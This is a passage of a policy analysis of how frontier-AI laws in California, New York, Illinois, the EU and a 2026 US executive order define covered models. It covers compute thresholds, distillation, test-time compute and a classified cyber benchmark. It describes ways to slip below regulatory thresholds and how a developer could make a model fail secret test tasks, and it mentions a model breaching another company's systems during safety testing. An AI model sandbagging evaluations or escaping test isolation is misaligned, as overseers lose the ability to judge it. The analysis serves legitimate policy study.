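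| RAISE Act, first version | Any AI model above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million; some distilled models | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for such models | New law |
| RAISE Act, amended | As in California | As in California | New law, with official advice possible each year from 2028 |
| SB 315, Illinois | As in California | As in California | New law, with official advice possible each year from 2029 |

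New York's copy exempts Empire AI, a public-private research consortium, and the state's accredited universities when they do academic research (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*, 2026). California has no academic exemption, so a Californian university with a hospital and large tuition income could in principle be a large frontier developer, although few universities could afford a training run of that size.

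The New York bill's section on civil penalties names only large frontier developers. A smaller company that failed to publish its report would break the law without facing a penalty under that section, so the lighter tier may be close to voluntary. New York's regulator can write rules to implement the Act and might use them to clarify what counts as a broad data set, but the Act does not expressly let it change the threshold.

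Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts it as the third state law built on the same template. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition of a frontier model and the same $500 million threshold as California. But from 2028 it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which California's legislature had decided against. A definition negotiated for a disclosure law therefore determines who needs an audit in Illinois, so wrongly including a company will be more expensive there.

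An earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), would have required a state department to review the definitions, as California does. The enacted version requires only a general annual report, which may recommend updates to the Act.

Because three states use the same threshold, it is easier to lower than to raise. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that these laws reach any developer whose models are accessible in the three states, which in effect means every major developer in the world. If California raised its threshold to 10²⁷ FLOP, the developer of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would still have to comply in New York and Illinois. If one state lowered its threshold to 10²⁵, developers of many more models would have to comply with that state's law.

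### More models above a fixed threshold

In June 2024, the Assembly committee analysing SB 1047 described the covered models as so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist". Eight months later, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 contains 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Europe's figure for systemic risk, and another 22 that might exceed it. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10²⁶, California's threshold: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, with a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, so an outsider could not tell whether it met California's definition. Some recent models on the list had no numerical estimate and may also have qualified.

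Epoch AI projects rapid growth from there. It first estimates the size of the largest training run each year from spending, chip performance and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models will be spread below the largest in roughly the historical pattern, and counts how many exceed a given threshold.

| Projected models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Total |
|---|---|
| By 2026 | about 10 |
| By the start of 2027 | about 30 |
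| By 2028 | about 80 |
| By 2030 | 235 |

These are the median figures. The projected total for 2030 is 61 if investment stalls, and 528 if AI attracts far more money and more companies reach the frontier. The projections count only notable models with their own training run, so versions fine-tuned from the same base count once. A state that counted each substantially modified version as a separate model could receive more reports than projected.

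It is hard to tell whether the field is following this projection. After Illinois passed its law, Crowell & Moring wrote that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, which sounds like fewer than projected. But "a handful" is imprecise, and many developers don't publish their training compute.

If the trend continues, the word "frontier" will soon be a poor description of what the laws cover. Epoch AI estimates that 10²⁶ FLOP, which was at the cutting edge in 2025, will be average for a notable model in 2030. Its report *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of that year will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest when it was written. Starting from Grok-3, that would be 4.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A model at California's threshold would then be as far behind the leaders as a model of 10²³ FLOP was behind Grok-3, and 10²³ FLOP is the level at which the EU starts to consider whether a model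 is general-purpose.

Raising the threshold once would not help for long. Epoch AI projects that the first model above 10²⁷ FLOP will come about a year after the first above 10²⁶, and that more than 100 models will exceed 10²⁷ FLOP by 2030. SB 1047's $100 million cost condition would also have fallen behind. That sum would buy only about five times as much compute in 2030 as in 2024, while the compute used in the largest training runs was growing 4.6-fold every year.

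### Whether the revenue line and annual review are enough

Critics can object that a fixed threshold continues to cover older models as the number of covered models grows. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will need either more capacity or a threshold that changes over time. Defenders of SB 53 can reply that the revenue cutoff limits the heavier duties to a small group of companies, and that the annual review gives the legislature a regular chance to update the threshold.

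The reply is fairly convincing on the burden of compliance. A large developer needs one framework however many models it has. It publishes a report only when it releases a new or substantially modified model, so a model from 2025 that is still in use in 2030 creates almost no new paperwork. The state doesn't have to test or approve anything, though with 235 covered models the Office of Emergency Services would have more incident reports to read. The argument is weaker for a company that releases dozens of ordinary models each year, because it would have to summarise a risk assessment for every one, although most of those summaries could be brief.

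The revenue figure will also become outdated. As the AI market grows, more developers will pass $500 million without becoming leaders in the field, and inflation will slowly have the same effect. The annual review covers this figure, with the stated goal of distinguishing "well-resourced" developers from others.

The Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, how simple the definitions are, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The Assembly committee expected that the department could recommend tests based on capability in place of compute or revenue. But "foundation model" is not among the terms under review, and the stated aim is for "frontier model" to apply to foundation models at the frontier. The department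 could still raise the subject of specialised systems, though its mandate doesn't require this.

That aim is also hard to reconcile with how the Act treats risk. A developer assessing catastrophic risk may disregard information that is publicly available elsewhere, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". A dangerous ability therefore still counts as a risk under the Act when dozens of models have it. If the legislature raises the threshold to 10²⁸ FLOP to keep pace with the frontier, the Act could stop covering all of those models at once. Continuing to cover older models would be over-inclusive only if they had become harmless or society had learned to defend against them.

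Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year according to estimates that Epoch AI cites. After five years at the slower rate, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 would need about 5 × 10²⁴, or $4 million of chip time at Heim and Koessler's prices. At the faster rate it would need about 2 × 10²², which a hobbyist could pay for. Raising the compute threshold would exclude more of these models, and the revenue threshold would not bring them in. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

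## Small models that match larger ones: distillation, compression and longer reasoning

Better algorithms lower the training compute needed for a given ability, but they take years to make a large difference. A company can get a similar result in days by training a small model on a larger one's answers. A user can get part of that gain in minutes by letting a small model generate more text before its final answer. Neither method adds much to the training compute that frontier-model laws count.

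### How ability comes apart from training compute

Language models ordinarily learn to predict the next token in text that people wrote, but in distillation the text comes from a stronger model, called the teacher. The developer gives the teacher many problems, keeps the good answers along with the reasoning that led to them, and trains a smaller model, called the student, to reproduce them. This lets the student learn by imitation, without repeating the long and expensive search that the teacher's training required.

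Compression reduces the memory and computation needed to run an existing model. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, and pruning removes parameters that contribute little. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter but only 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits in the memory of a good laptop. Quantising a model this far usually causes some loss of quality.

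Quantisation and distillation have different legal effects. Quantising a model does not change the compute used to train it, and the European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. A developer that quantises its own systemic-risk model therefore still has a systemic-risk model, though many more people can now run it. Distillation can transfer an ability to a separate model trained with much less compute, and that model may fall outside the definition.

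*Beyond Training* reports four ways, identified by other researchers, to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a small model into a larger one, or use far more computation when the model answers. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado concludes that models with identical capabilities may face different legal rules.

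### A worked example: DeepSeek's distilled models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, according to *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026). DeepSeek also released a family of smaller models distilled from R1, which it made by fine-tuning other companies' open models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters.

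*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained the Qwen students on about 800,000 samples it had selected using R1, and that they did better than small models DeepSeek had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the students with 32 and 70 billion parameters also beat OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematics tasks.

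The standard formula gives a rough estimate of the computation at each stage. The estimate uses 15 trillion training tokens for the teacher, because Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, says leading models seemed to use around that many. For the students' original training, it uses 18 trillion, the European Commission's figure for an unnamed model with 1.54 billion parameters. It also assumes that each sample is 5,000 tokens long, for a total of 4 billion tokens, and that each student trains on them once.

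| Stage | Parameters in use | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 37 billion | 15 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating the samples with the teacher | 37 billion | 4 billion | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Original training of the smallest student | 1.54 billion | 18 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| Distillation into the smallest student | 1.54 billion | 4 billion | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Original training of the 32-billion student | 32 billion | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
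| Distillation into the 32-billion student | 32 billion | 4 billion | 7.7 × 10²⁰ |

Generating text takes two operations per parameter per token, instead of the six needed for training, because the model only runs forward. The table leaves out the teacher's reinforcement learning and any samples that DeepSeek threw away, so the true totals are somewhat higher.

Training the smallest student took about a twentieth of the compute used to train its teacher. The 32-billion-parameter student took about as much as the teacher, because the teacher uses so few of its parameters at a time. The distillation step, which added the reasoning ability, took only about 0.02% of the compute used for each student's original training. At the chip prices Heim and Koessler assumed, that is about $26 for the smallest student and $540 for the larger one. Even if the samples were several times longer and the students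 were trained on them several times, the cost would be trivial for a company.

### Whose compute the EU and California would count

The European Commission's annex on training compute does not require developers to count "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation". For the systemic-risk threshold, they do count the student's original training, the distillation run and the generation of any samples they keep private. The total for the 32-billion-parameter student is still about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold.

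Adding the compute used to train the teacher would bring the total to 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still below 10²⁵, so excluding it makes no difference for DeepSeek. The exclusion would matter if the teacher had used more compute. If a company trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and distilled it into the same 32-billion-parameter student, only the teacher would be presumed to pose systemic risk.

The rule on generated data can also presume that a student model poses systemic risk while leaving out a better one. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 billion parameters entirely on private text from a teacher with 200 billion active parameters. The company generates 30 trillion tokens and keeps the best 10 trillion. Training the student takes only 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, but generating all 30 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the student is presumed to pose systemic risk. A company that distils the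 same teacher with 800,000 well-chosen samples could produce a better student and stay far below the threshold.

It is also unclear who would be responsible for a student model like DeepSeek's, because DeepSeek fine-tuned models that others had built. The Commission's indicator of a significant modification is a third of the compute used to train the original model, and the distillation run used about 1,500 times less than that. A company relying on the indicator would conclude that it had no duties. But the Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and a large gain in mathematics and coding arguably does.

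If a company distils its own model, another rule may apply. The guidelines treat a developer's later work on a model as part of the same lifecycle, and they mention distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to decide what counts as a separate model. On a broad reading, a student of a systemic-risk model would receive the same classification as its teacher. A narrower reading, under which the student is usually a separate model, seems more likely, though the guidelines give no example. A student usually has its own large pre-training run, which is where the Commission says a lifecycle starts, and the annex would hardly need to exclude the teacher's compute if teacher and student were always the same model.

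California's SB 53 doesn't mention distillation. It counts the compute used for later modifications to an existing model, but training a student doesn't modify the teacher, so the teacher's compute probably doesn't count toward the student's total. It is less clear whether the compute used to generate samples counts, but in DeepSeek's case the amount is too small to matter. Both students in the table used at most about a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold, and on the same assumptions the student with 70 billion parameters used about a thirteenth.

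Even a large frontier developer might not have to consider what its student models can do. The definition of catastrophic risk covers the developer's "use" of a frontier model, which could include using it to teach a smaller one. But the New York State Senate text, like California's, also requires an incident "involving a frontier model" in which that model does one of the listed things. If a small student model helped someone make a weapon, the frontier model would have been involved only as its teacher.

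Adding the teacher's compute to the student's total would be a poor remedy. Companies use large models to train very limited ones, for example by having a chatbot label a million emails and training a spam filter on the labels. If the chatbot's 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP counted toward the filter's total, the filter would exceed every threshold, and only the requirement of generality would exclude it from the legal definitions. Developers also often don't know how much compute went into someone else's model. And because the public web now contains so much AI-generated text, almost any new language model has learned something from earlier ones.

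### New York's clause on distilled models

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, took a more selective approach. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of them if computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

The New York State Senate text defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". The capability requirement excludes the spam filter. The $5 million cost floor was meant to exclude cheap projects, but the figure apparently began as part of the definition of a large developer in the Senate bill's first version, from March 2025.

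DeepSeek's students would have been outside the clause because their teacher was trained with about a thirtieth of 10²⁶ operations and so wasn't a frontier model. A student of a frontier model would often have been outside it too. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the clause's $5 million threshold buys about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the compute used for the 32-billion-parameter student, including its original training. The Act also counted only the "final training run". If that meant the distillation step alone, the relevant cost was $540.

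The duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, so a small company that paid $6 million to copy a leading model would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The clause would mostly have covered the mid-sized versions that leading laboratories make of their own models. Those laboratories would have needed a safety protocol for each version and couldn't have released any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have been a useful protection against a laboratory testing its largest model carefully and its popular smaller one hardly at all, but it would have done little about copying by others.

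The wording left other gaps. It didn't cover a student trained from another student, because the teacher had to meet the main definition. A developer could have used the teacher to grade a student's answers in reinforcement learning, which arguably isn't supervised learning. And a student that matched its teacher only in virology would be a serious concern, but it might not have had "similar or equivalent capabilities" overall.

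The clause disappeared when New York adopted California's definitions in March 2026. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole bill with California's text or veto it, then negotiated a compromise with its sponsor. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) calls the governor's proposal a complete rewrite, though legislators won back some provisions.

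There seems to be no public explanation of why the distillation clause in particular was removed. The governor's memorandum set out objections to the bill as a whole, and the clause was probably dropped to match California's law. Lowering the cost floor and comparing dangerous abilities instead of overall ones could have fixed it. The amended Act takes effect without the clause on 1 January 2027.

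### Computation at answering time

A user can also improve a model's results without training anything. The simplest way is to try repeatedly. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that has a 5% chance of answering correctly on each attempt has about a 92% chance of producing at least one right answer in 50 independent attempts. The user still has to recognise the right answer, so this works best where answers are easy to check. The user can check a computer program by running its tests, whereas checking a laboratory procedure may take weeks and cost a lot of money.

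When answers are hard to check, a user can have the model answer many times and take the most common answer, a method called majority voting. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* reports that this raised the score of R1-Zero, an early version of R1, from 71.0% to 86.7% on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition. The extra attempts added nothing to its training compute. Reasoning models like R1 also produce long working for each answer, and agents go further by calling tools, keeping notes and correcting their own mistakes.

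The computation used in answering is small compared with training. Fifty answers of 10,000 tokens each from a 32-billion-parameter model take about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of what the model took to train. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability which needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ if the model uses enough computation when answering. The paper presents this as an illustration, not a measurement, and the ratio surely varies between tasks. But a hundredfold reduction in training computation would take a model from California's threshold to a tenth of Europe's.

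Caputo warned in early 2025 that reasoning models would undermine laws based on the scale of pre-training. He doubted that the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations would cover these models unless regulators read the words "used for training" quite broadly. The Commission's guidelines, published that July, partly addressed this by counting all compute meant to improve the model before release, including reinforcement learning. They don't count what users do with the model afterwards.

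Counting the computation used to run a model towards the threshold would be difficult. A total over the model's lifetime would mostly measure its popularity. A harmless chatbot with 32 billion parameters that gave a billion 1,000-token answers a day would use 10²⁵ FLOP in about five months. Computation per answer is a more relevant measure, but the user chooses how much to use. A developer that publishes a model for download can't know whether someone will run it once or 10,000 times on the same problem.

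A regulator could instead require that capability tests use plenty of computation, many attempts and good tools, so that the results show what a determined user could get from the model. This would improve the tests on models the law already covers, but models below the threshold would still not be tested.

### How fast models are shrinking

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, measured how quickly smaller models are becoming more capable. Puri used results for more than 5,000 open language models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Each model's score was its average on six benchmarks, which covered areas such as mathematics, science questions and following instructions. For each date, Puri took all the models that had reached a given score and found the size that a quarter of them were at or below.

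The model size needed to score 35% fell roughly tenfold in a year. The sizes needed for other scores between 30% and 50% also fell substantially, and the trend was similar on each benchmark. The highest score on the leaderboard was 52%, so 35% was respectable at the time but not a leading result.

Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to do well on these benchmarks, and that a high score doesn't prove a model is useful. The dates are also approximate, because each is the date a configuration file first appeared in the model's online folder. A further limitation for legal definitions is that Puri measured parameter count, which determines what hardware can run a model, rather than training compute. Developers have been training small models on ever more data, so a tenfold fall in size could mean a much smaller fall in compute.

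#### Harm campaigns on ordinary hardware

Puri then estimated how much computing power an attacker would need to run four kinds of campaign using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters: disinformation, email fraud against a company, voice-cloning scams and the mass production of fake nude images. Puri based the scale of each on a real case or a well-documented type of fraud. For disinformation, this was a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum.

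Puri divided each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio, measured the computing needed to generate each piece on an older data-centre chip, and ran simulations with different lengths, model sizes and timescales. Puri then widened the ranges by a factor of ten in each direction to allow for computing the simulations had missed and for more efficient methods. A single such chip or a high-end Apple desktop could supply the computing for much of the range for every campaign. Ten of the older chips, which cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would supply more than even the upper estimates require.

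These figures measure the cost of producing material, not whether it would fool anyone. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved models of this size are good enough for the campaigns, though some evidence suggests they are. In one experiment Puri cites, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and as persuasive as many larger models. The email simulation assumes that the attacker has already broken into the company's accounts, which is a large part of the work.

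Most of these harms differ from the ones that frontier laws address. A fraud that costs a company $50 million is serious but far below California's $1 billion threshold, and many separate scams don't count as a single incident. Leaving these small models out of SB 53 is therefore not clearly under-inclusion. Leaving them out comes closer to under-inclusion in Europe, where systemic risk includes large-scale harmful manipulation.

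#### Why a lower threshold would catch the wrong users

Puri's second result matters more for drafting. If small models can do harm, lawmakers could lower the compute limits to cover them. To test this response, Puri estimated how much computation five ordinary business and research tasks need, and concluded that each needed more than any of the harm campaigns did.

That claim is too strong as stated. The paper doesn't list totals for the campaigns in the same form as for the ordinary tasks, but its assumptions allow a rough calculation for the disinformation campaign. It assumes 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each, written by models with 2 to 30 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, generating the posts takes between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

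| Task | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training a recommendation engine once | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Disinformation campaign (calculated from Puri's assumptions) | 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Four hours of object recognition in one self-driving car | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
| Screening a day's email for fraud at a 1,000-person company | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| A day's transcription at a 20-seat call centre | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |

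The two smallest tasks need far less compute than the campaign. The email figure seems to contain an error, since 1,000 employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each makes 10 million tokens, but the paper uses 800,000. The corrected estimate is about 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same as the version of the campaign that needs the least compute.

Puri's policy conclusion still holds after these corrections, because it only requires that harmful and ordinary uses overlap. A limit low enough to stop the disinformation campaign that uses the least compute would also stop an academic protein study, a recommendation engine and a few hours of driving. Far more people do such things than run disinformation campaigns, so nearly everyone affected would be someone the limit was not meant to stop.

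The table mostly concerns the computation used to run models, so it applies most directly to proposals to limit or monitor access to chips. Training thresholds have the same problem at different values. Training a model with 2 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. A threshold low enough to include that model would be close to the 10²² that Europe's AI Office proposed for general-purpose models and then abandoned. Without a test of generality, such a threshold would also cover transcription and weather models.

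### Whether new dangers appear first in the largest models

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this and still want to keep them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, argues that the thresholds are meant to catch dangers that no model yet poses. The most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so a new dangerous ability would probably appear first in such models. The article recommends that regulators have those models tested and, if the tests find nothing, raise the threshold for the next generation. It argues that testing every new model would burden start-ups and mostly waste effort.

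The article concedes that dangerous abilities will probably "trickle down to smaller models" and leaves that problem aside. How serious it is depends on how long the trickle takes, and evidence since then suggests that it is often about a year or less:

- OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. About four months later, R1 reportedly matched it on many reasoning and mathematics tests, with training compute of perhaps a third of Europe's systemic-risk threshold.
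- Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. By January 2026, according to Puri, several open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer had overtaken Claude 3.5 on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous answers.
- If the tenfold annual fall in size held for a dangerous ability, one that first appeared in a model with 300 billion parameters would fit into 30 billion a year later. That is small enough for a good home computer.

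None of these results directly measures a dangerous ability. Votes on Chatbot Arena reflect what users like, and the distilled students' best-known gains are in mathematics and coding, where developers can check answers automatically and keep only the good ones. Developers can check reported software flaws in a similar way, so the ability to find them may spread quickly. Helping with a pathogen depends more on obscure facts and practical experience, which small models have less room to store and developers can't check as easily, so that ability could take longer to spread.

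The defence also applies only to general-purpose models. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that compute thresholds give misplaced reassurance because specialised systems can be dangerous at a tiny fraction of the size. They cite the Ukrainian armed forces' use of models with only millions of parameters on modest hardware, and a Chinese-made dataset for training models to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied warships. These aren't failures of frontier-model laws, which were never meant to stop armies from building targeting systems, but they show that military abilities needn't appear first in the largest models. The drug-discovery software that suggested new poisons in 2022 shows the same for dangerous chemical abilities.

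For general-purpose models, a compute threshold works reasonably well as an early warning. If a developer's tests show that its largest model can write effective attack software, the regulator may have about a year before people can run a comparable model at home. Software companies could use that time to fix flaws, and DNA suppliers could improve their screening after a similar warning about biology. When the smaller models arrive, the European Commission could designate them individually if it knows about them and they are general-purpose. California would need a new law to cover them, and neither could recall copies that people had already downloaded.

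## The 2026 American order: coverage decided by a secret test of cyber ability

A definition based on what models can do covers a small model that performs as well as a large one, even if the small model falls below a compute threshold. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order with such a definition, limited to the danger of attacks on computer systems. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), defines a "covered frontier model" as one that scores high enough on a government test. It sets no minimum for compute, parameters, cost or revenue, and the model needn't be general-purpose. But both the test and the required score are secret.

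### Who decides and what is voluntary

The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

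The second was to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners. News reports often describe them as coming before public release, which may be weeks or months later.

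Unlike most frontier-model laws, the order also attaches a benefit to coverage. It directs federal agencies to help defenders such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, because a model that can help an attacker find flaws in a system can also help the system's owner find them.

Developers don't have to take part, and the order's section on frontier models states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit, though this limit applies only to that section. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, observes that the limit leaves export controls untouched and that a covered model would be a strong candidate for them. A developer who volunteers a model could therefore supply the evidence for restricting it. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* suggests that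 a company may still have reason to volunteer, because early contact may earn it credibility with the security agencies and some influence over who the trusted partners are.

### What the government has published

The government has published almost nothing about the benchmark. A White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been complete by the 1 August deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The benchmark and the threshold are classified, and Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration would not disclose the unclassified framework either.

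The next day officials went over the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Researchers, allied governments and companies outside the process would not get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company that had not been at the briefing might have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms.

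Little more became public in the autumn. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the NSA's deputy director did not say in late August which companies were participating. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies in early September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished a week later. On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that the order provides no public definition of "covered frontier model".

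The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had already stopped publishing another source of public evidence, its reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause the reports while the order was put into effect.

### Small hacking models and large harmless ones

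Suppose a security start-up trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 1.2 trillion tokens of code, flaw reports and records of successful attacks. By the usual formula, training takes about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or some $35,000 of chip time at Heim and Koessler's prices. Europe's compute threshold for general-purpose models is twice as high, and California's for frontier models is 2,000 times as high. Even if the model were better than any chatbot at breaking into company networks, it would fall below every compute threshold described so far. The 2026 order could still cover it, because coverage depends only on the test score.

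A capability trigger can also reduce over-inclusion. A transcriber and a weather model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would both score zero on a hacking test, so their developers wouldn't have to show that the models were narrow, as the transcriber's developer must in Europe. A good test of the dangerous ability could reduce both kinds of error at once, unlike a change to a compute threshold.

The test should also age better. *Legal Considerations* argues that a definition based on capability stays accurate when algorithms improve, because it doesn't depend on a proxy such as compute. If another company built an equally good hacking model next year with a tenth of the computation, that model would get the same score. And if the NSA found that it had set the threshold badly, it could presumably change it at once, whereas an ordinary American regulation must usually go through public notice and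 comment, which *Legal Considerations* says can take from several months to several years.

There is one documented case of the government getting early access to what appears to be a specialised cyber model. Forlini reports that Google said on 21 July that it had made 3.5 Flash Cyber available to the government before release. The name suggests a security version of one of Google's smaller, faster models. The early access came before the framework existed, and nobody outside the process knows whether the model would count as covered.

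The hypothetical start-up is much less likely than Google to submit its model. It may not have been at the August briefing, it can't look up the threshold, and it has no duty to ask. The order doesn't limit the benchmark to models that developers submit, so the NSA could test a model that anyone can download or buy. But testing after release would be too late for early access, and designating a model already on thousands of computers would change little. DiMolfetta's report that the NSA wants access to "all" models suggests that the agency is aware of the problem, although "all" may mean only the leading companies' models.

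### What a capability test can miss

A model's score on a hacking test depends heavily on how much effort the testers put in. Suppose the law covers any model that solves half the tasks on a benchmark, and a particular model has a 2% chance of solving each task per attempt. With one attempt per task, it solves about 2% of them and looks harmless. With 35 independent attempts, the same model solves just over half and becomes a covered frontier model, and with 100 it solves 87%. A real attacker can often make 100 attempts, so a benchmark that allows only one would be badly under-inclusive. Better tools and prompts also raise the score.

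The NSA is probably better placed than most to deal with this, since it employs people to break into computer systems. Cyber ability is also easier to test than the abilities of biological tools, where a successful test may create the hazard. A tester can have the model attack copies of real software on an isolated network and see whether it breaks in. But the isolation can fail. In August, Meta became the third major laboratory to disclose that a model had breached another company's systems during safety testing (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

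#### Timing

Like any capability test, the benchmark needs a model to run on, so developers can't use it at the planning stage to find out whether a model will be covered. The order partly addresses this by letting developers ask about models under development, so the NSA could test a partly trained version. But WSGR Data Advisor points out that the order sets no deadline for the government's answer, so a company that asks in March about a model due in May might still be waiting when it has to decide.

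A model's abilities also change after release, as users connect it to new tools or train it further. A model that scored just below the threshold in September might score well above it by Christmas with better software around it, but the order doesn't provide for retesting.

#### Dangers other than hacking

The order applies only to cyber capabilities. It would not cover a chatbot that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but wrote poor code, or a protein-design tool, whatever it designed. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* warns that models like Anthropic's Mythos, which are already very good at hacking, could also become good at advising bioterrorists.

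This gap may not matter much at first for the largest general-purpose models. They tend to improve at many things together, so one good enough at biology to cause concern would often pass the hacking threshold too, and the government would get to see it, but specialised biological tools would never qualify that way.

#### Secrecy

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Published questions end up in training data, which makes high scores less meaningful. A developer who knew the tasks could also make a model fail only those tasks. And a list of attacks that the NSA considers dangerous would be useful to foreign intelligence services.

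None of this explains why the public can't know what kinds of ability count, how many attempts the testers allow or how a developer can object. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the criteria, the companies involved and the trusted partners would stay hidden. WSGR Data Advisor points out that a developer can do little to contest a designation when the standard is undefined and the record is classified. If the threshold were too high, the error would be even harder to notice than a mistaken designation, because dangerous models would be missing from a list that outsiders can't read.

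The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. The assessment would take time, which could be a problem if the whole window is 30 days, but it seems worth some delay because it would catch technical mistakes without publishing the test. It would not help a start-up work out whether its model is covered, so the government would also need to publish a description of the abilities that count.

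### The 2023 definition of a dual-use foundation model

The order that President Biden signed in 2023 also contained a definition based on dangerous ability, apart from its two compute thresholds. *Legal Considerations* reproduces it in full. A "dual-use foundation model" had to:

- learn from broad data, generally without human-labelled examples;
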